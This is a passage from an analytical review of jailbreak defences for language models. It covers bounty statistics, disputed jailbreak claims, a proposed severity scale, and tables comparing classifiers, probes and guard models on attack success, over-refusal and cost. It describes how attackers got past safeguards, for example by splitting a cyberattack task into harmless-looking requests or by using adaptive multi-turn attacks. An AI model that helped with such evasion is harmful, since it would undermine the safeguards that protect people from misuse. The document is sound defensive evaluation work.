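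0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

This is a one-sided p-value of 0.15, which is weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the first. If the final system's test had used 695,000 queries and found three vulnerabilities, about the same rate, the p-value would have been about 0.01. The test was too small to show an improvement of this size reliably.

The evidence is better for reading the prompt and answer together, as all three later systems do. Combined, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers (one-sided p just under 0.05). Grouping the systems after seeing the results makes this evidence weaker than the p-value suggests, but there was also good reason to expect the improvement.

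These calculations understate the uncertainty because the queries are not independent. The final system received about 114 queries per hour of testing, so people were probably using scripts to send many variations of the same idea. Someone who finds one weakness may also find related ones. If vulnerabilities always came in pairs, the intervals would be roughly 1.4 times as wide.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their marking lists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. The samples probably helped attackers, while the lower rewards may have discouraged them from reporting partial success, so it is hard to tell which systems these changes favoured. The guarded models differed too, although Cunningham and colleagues think the classifiers mattered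 more.

Time to discovery is no better a measure. The only vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, and the paper notes that the first vulnerability in every other system was found sooner. But the fastest of 13 discoveries in one system will usually be quicker than the only discovery in another, even if the two systems are equally hard to break. The average time was 33 hours for the two-stage cascade, slightly longer than for the final system.

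### What "no universal jailbreak found" supports

In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, no attack got the system to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result applies only to its own participants and conditions.

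Participants in Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 also found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If attackers found them at a constant rate, this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of more than one per 330 hours. That limit would still allow ten people working full-time to find one in less than a week, on average. A constant rate is also doubtful, because attackers learn as they go, and in the public demonstration all the successes came at the end.

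Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had tested its new models for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). In its launch announcement, Anthropic also said that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. This progress is a reason to expect that a longer test would have succeeded.

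Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is probably impossible, and that it aims to make such jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. The bounty gives this claim some support. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's announcement had also given the number of participants, their experience and the size of the reward.

Pliny the Liberator's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 raised a different question, which is what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim. The company said that the hacker had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general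 information that was already public.

These objections are reasonable, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and it used a different standard from the one in its bounties. In the bounties, an answer counts if it has half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, even if the same information is available in a library. An independent grader could settle such a dispute by comparing the answers with both an unprotected model's answers and public sources.

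According to Willison (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris made a similar argument about the Amazon researchers' bypass. She wrote that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it, and that the researchers then turned the results into test scripts by hand. Willison agrees with her that calling this a jailbreak is absurd, because fixing security flaws is an ordinary part of programming.

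### The proposed severity scale

Software companies already rate security flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is an attempt to do the same for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four criteria:

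| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on one vulnerability | Works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or is still confidential | Already public |

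If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, had no quick fix, or became more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak. This discretion is necessary because a narrow jailbreak that was hard to find but extremely dangerous could get a low total.

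Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon researchers' bypass would probably get CJS-0 too, because weaker models could do everything it unlocked.

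The scale would make a red-team report more informative than a simple count, in which an attack that took 100 hours to find counts the same as one that took 30 minutes. However, a jailbreak scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, so a weakness reported privately may get a lower rating than one made public. Companies that base rewards or repair times on the rating should leave discoverability out of those decisions.

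A shared scale also doesn't settle who does the scoring. In AI Frontiers, outside testers, including the head of FAR.AI, complained that AI companies listen to their reports but dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee any action. Ferreira describes the Frontier Model Forum's proposal as similar to the software scale. Because the forum is an industry body, an independent scorer would still be useful for disputed cases.

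## Comparing the defences on robustness, over-refusal and cost

Few tests compare several defences against the same attacks, using the same model and judge, and none covers every main kind of defence.

### Adding classifiers to a refusal-trained model

Sharma and colleagues ran the same attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without their chemical-weapons classifiers. With refusal training alone, the model gave harmful answers to 86% of the attack prompts. Adding the classifiers reduced this to less than 5% (4.4% according to Anthropic's announcement).

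The researchers started with ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with combinations of jailbreak techniques. They took techniques from published research and from Anthropic's own attacks on prototype classifiers, and added changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. They dropped any prompt that did not get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They also kept a separate set of 5,681 prompts whose techniques did not appear in the classifiers' training data. An answer counted as harmful if it was not a refusal and covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answers, including two harmful ones.

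All the prompts had worked on an unprotected model, and 86% still worked on the model with refusal training, so the training stopped only about one in seven. This fits the replay of human-written attacks, in which safety training cut the success rate from 16% to 14%. Refusal training evidently does little against prompts designed to defeat it. The 86% is a poor guide to how often ordinary harmful requests succeed, because Claude models refuse those far more often. It also describes a model from 2024, and OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that adversarial training has improved since then.

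The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their own collection of jailbreaks, so the 4.4% figure is probably too favourable. People later found a universal jailbreak for a similar system within a week. The test also didn't try the classifiers on a model without refusal training, so it can't show how much the model's refusals contribute to the combined defence.

### The same weights with and without safeguards

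A newer comparison is between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 uses a cascade of a probe and a classifier, like Anthropic's earlier weapons safeguards. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for flaws in Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no such score for Fable 5.1, because in all of Anthropic's tests of cyberattack ability the classifiers fired consistently and sent the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 is about as capable at cyberattacks as Opus 4.8. The classifiers block the new model's added capability, but an attacker can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give.

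The classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test, which includes both prohibited uses and high-risk dual-use ones. A perfect score on a fixed set doesn't show how well they detect harmful requests disguised in new ways. For a related test on finding software flaws, Anthropic took its examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. That test probably contains few requests of the kinds that probes miss, which are the most likely to get past the first stage of the safeguards.

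Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded about 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1, almost the same as against Fable 5. The system card doesn't include a run of this attacker with the classifiers off, so we can't tell how much of the resistance comes from them. Anthropic also writes that its production safeguards help with the model's failures in long conversations about biological weapons, but gives no figure.

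Outside testers had little success. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no complete exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they reached an exploit with help from a weaker model. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't easily stop this, because the goal never appears in the conversation. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much by themselves, which would make these results harmless, but the system card reports no test of that.

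### Nine defences on matched attacks

Hong and colleagues tested nine defences on the same 100 harmful requests, with up to 20 attacks. They ran all nine on five open-weight models, and the first five in the table on six commercial models as well. Accuracy is the share of correct answers to harmless multiple-choice questions, and the refusal figures are for harmless open-ended tasks.

| Defence | Attack success, without → with | Change in accuracy | Change in refusals | Time per run |
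|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter (phrase list) | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 points | +29.5 points | 9.1 s |
| Back-translation (reconstructs the prompt from the answer) | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | +2.6 | 15.1 s |
| Input filter (word list) | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 | +35.9 | 5.6 s |
| JailGuard (compares answers to altered prompts) | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | +26.4 | 79.9 s |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | +0.4 | 104.4 s |
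| PrimeGuard (routes requests by risk) | 37.9% → 6.9% | −4.0 | +2.3 | 23.7 s |
| Perplexity filter, on the answer | 37.7% → 34.9% | −0.8 | +0.3 | 1.2 s |
| GradSafe | 38.3% → 36.8% | −3.0 | +0.5 | 12.1 s |
| RPO (adds an optimised safety prompt) | 37.9% → 41.2% | −1.8 | +2.8 | 12.8 s |

On the commercial models, every defence that stopped most attacks also made the model far less useful for ordinary work. The output filter cut accuracy from 89% to about 29%. But both filters are crude baselines that look for listed words or phrases and refusal-like wording, so their results provide almost no evidence about trained classifiers. The study also left out refusal training and linear probes, and it tested only single-turn attacks.

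Back-translation added few refusals but sharply reduced accuracy, because the model often answered a reconstructed question that differed from the real one. Measuring over-refusal alone can therefore miss harm to ordinary users. PrimeGuard had the best balance, although it lost about 12 points on a test of following detailed instructions.

Grouping the defences by type is little help to a builder choosing between them. On commercial models, the average attack success rate was 9.5% with output screening, 9.9% with input screening and 13.7% with changes to the prompt. On the open-weight models, input screening did better, with 7.4% against 10.0% for output screening. Each type contains only one or two methods, so a single weak method can change the ranking.

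RPO made answers less safe according to the main judge's ratings. In 17.7% of all attacks tested, the answer was safe without RPO and harmful with it. The ratings from two other judges showed a small improvement. When a defence has an effect this small, whether it seems to help can depend on which judge is used.

### Attack success and over-refusal together

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows a selection of them. Attack success is the average over nine attacks, over-refusal is measured on the harmless XSTest prompts, and time is the total response time on XSTest.

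| Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Prompt Guard (small classifier from Meta) | 0% | 100% | 14.2 s |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
| JBShield (compares activations) | 3.6% | 87.6% | 11.0 s |
| Intention Analysis | 4.2% | 32.4% | 15.7 s |
| SafeProbing (checks for harm during generation) | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
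| Goal Prioritization (tells the model to put safety first) | 6.2% | 17.6% | 14.3 s |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| Self-evaluation | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 s |

No attacks succeeded against Prompt Guard because it blocked everything. SafeProbing is the best choice here because it let few attacks succeed and didn't increase over-refusal. On Qwen3.5 4B, however, it raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 7.6%. JBShield refused 39.6% of harmless prompts on that model, less than half its rate on Llama.

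Self-evaluation only halved the attack success rate. In a separate test on agents, it blocked every harmful final answer under three attacks. But under one of them, 94% of the agents' plans were still unsafe, so a harmless final answer is weak evidence of safety for an agent that can act before it answers. Under the same attack, the average run took 503 seconds instead of 122.

### Why one defence can get two results

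Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, also tested Prompt Guard, with nearly opposite results. Prompt Guard let through 94% of prompts from an automated attack called TAP and flagged only about 2% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, judging by its normalised score. The two teams must have used different versions or settings. SmoothLLM cut attack success from 34% to 20% in Mia and colleagues' test but raised it from 24% to 30% in Wang and colleagues'. A builder therefore can't rely on a published figure for a named defence without copying the tested configuration.

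A defence with a good average can also fail completely against one attack. In Wang and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, had the lowest average attack success rate when it checked prompts. It cut the average success rate of eight of the nine attacks from 15.2% to 3.7%. But it did not stop the ninth, X-Teaming, in which another model adapts its messages over several turns. That attack's success rate went from 91% to 92%. Even with Gradient Cuff, the best defence against X-Teaming, the rate was 64%. Services that allow long conversations should test adaptive multi-turn attacks separately, because an average over mostly single-turn attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence stops them.

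### The defences side by side

The rows for refusal training and trained classifiers come from the same test. Each of the other rows comes from a different test, so its before-and-after figures are much more informative than comparisons with other rows.

| Defence | Best evidence | Robustness (attack success) | Over-refusal | Extra compute and delay | Access needed | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
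| Refusal training | Sharma and colleagues | Nearly 100% → 86% on selected attacks | No comparable number | None per answer | Weights | Any in the training data; tested on chemical weapons |
| Confidence signal | SelfGrader, Llama 3 8B | 9.98% → 0.11% | 1.9% of harmless prompts flagged | 0.77 s | Next-token probabilities | Those listed in the grading prompt |
| Linear probe | Cunningham and colleagues | About 1.4% on recorded attacks; no comparable undefended rate | Set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chat | Almost no compute | Activations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
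| Trained classifiers on prompt and answer | Sharma and colleagues | 86% → 4.4% | +0.38 points on real traffic | 23.7% more compute | Text, plus training data | Chemical weapons |
| Open guard model on the prompt | WildGuard, in Wang and colleagues | 23.7% → 14.3% | About 12% of OR-Bench prompts flagged | Usually under 0.5 s | Text | Broad categories |
| Self-examination | Mia and colleagues | 34.0% → 17.8% | 8.0% → 5.2% on XSTest | 0.8 s | Text | Those named in the question |
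| Self-revision alone | SafeBehavior's ablation | About 50% → 9.6% | No comparable number | Another full answer; no streaming | Text | Those in the written policy |
| Trained self-check | Answer-Then-Check, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% → 0.7% | 6.4% → 0.8% on XSTest | About a third more time on maths problems (on Qwen) | Weights | Those in the training data |

The largest improvements in the table were measured on small models, mostly against old or automated attacks. The classifiers have a less impressive figure than SelfGrader or Answer-Then-Check, but paid people have spent thousands of hours attacking them, which is a good reason to trust them more. Nobody has tested SelfGrader or Answer-Then-Check that way, so they may be better or worse than the classifiers under the same attacks.

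### What a second layer adds

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and either can block an answer. The share that gets past both is

missed by both = missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. That share rises to 4% if the second layer misses 40% of the attacks the first missed, and to 10% if both layers miss the same attacks.

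In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B alone gave harmful answers to 7.8% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. The original Llama Guard let through 56.3% of the same prompts. If their errors were independent, the two together would have let through 4.4%, but they let through 6.2%, because Llama Guard missed about four fifths of the prompts that beat the model. Errors don't always overlap like this. Against a multi-turn attack called ActorAttack, WildGuard and the model together let through 15.0%, slightly less than the 17.2% expected from independent errors.

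A second layer also adds false positives. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the two together block between 1% and 2%. To keep the total at 1%, the builder may have to set each layer's false positive rate to 0.5%, and both will then miss more attacks. With the normal distributions from the earlier threshold example, a layer that misses 10% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% would miss about 15% at 0.5%. Two such layers would together miss 2.3% if their misses were independent. If they missed the same attacks but flagged different harmless requests, they would miss 15%, compared with 10% for a single layer set to 1%.

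The reverse holds in a cascade where both stages must flag a request before the system blocks it. If two independent stages each miss 10% of harmful requests, the cascade misses 19%, but its false positive rate is the product of the two stages' rates.

Builders should therefore measure a new layer on the attacks that already get past the others. In Sharma and colleagues' replay, the output classifier missed a quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The most promising layers to combine are those that use different information, such as probes and text classifiers. A good result on fixed prompts still overstates robustness, because an adaptive attacker will look for prompts that both layers miss.

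### Choosing a combination

**A provider of a closed model** can use every defence in the table. Refusal training should cover the full range of harms, since it adds no computation to each answer. For the few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic, the best-supported addition is a linear probe on all traffic, followed by a classifier that checks the prompt and answer together. Anthropic's version adds about 1% to compute and refuses about 0.05% of traffic. The provider also needs to review activity across conversations, because neither stage can detect a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts. Rewriting answers is hard to justify here, because it prevents streaming and hasn't been shown to improve safety when good checks are already in place.

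When someone runs a service on an open-weight model, no provider adds classifiers to it. The simplest good combination pairs a model that has strong refusal training with a current guard model, such as Qwen3Guard, that classifies each answer together with its prompt. Someone with labelled data can add a probe with little extra compute, but should train it on legitimate requests about dangerous subjects as well as harmful ones. Someone who can fine-tune the model could also try Answer-Then-Check, though it lowered Llama's scores on general tests by two to four points.

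**A developer with only API access** can't change the weights or read activations, but the provider's refusal training still applies, and sometimes its classifiers do too. Safety instructions in the system prompt are the cheapest addition, and Anthropic's own instructions prevented most of Fable 5.1's failures on plain harmful requests. The developer can then add a guard model on their own server or, if users can wait, a second call that checks the draft. These checks are most valuable for harms that matter to the service and that the provider's classifiers don't cover. The developer should also test harmless requests before launch, since the same kind of instruction can affect models very differently. In Mia and colleagues' test, Self-Reminder raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 4.8% on Qwen3.5 4B, but from 8% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B.
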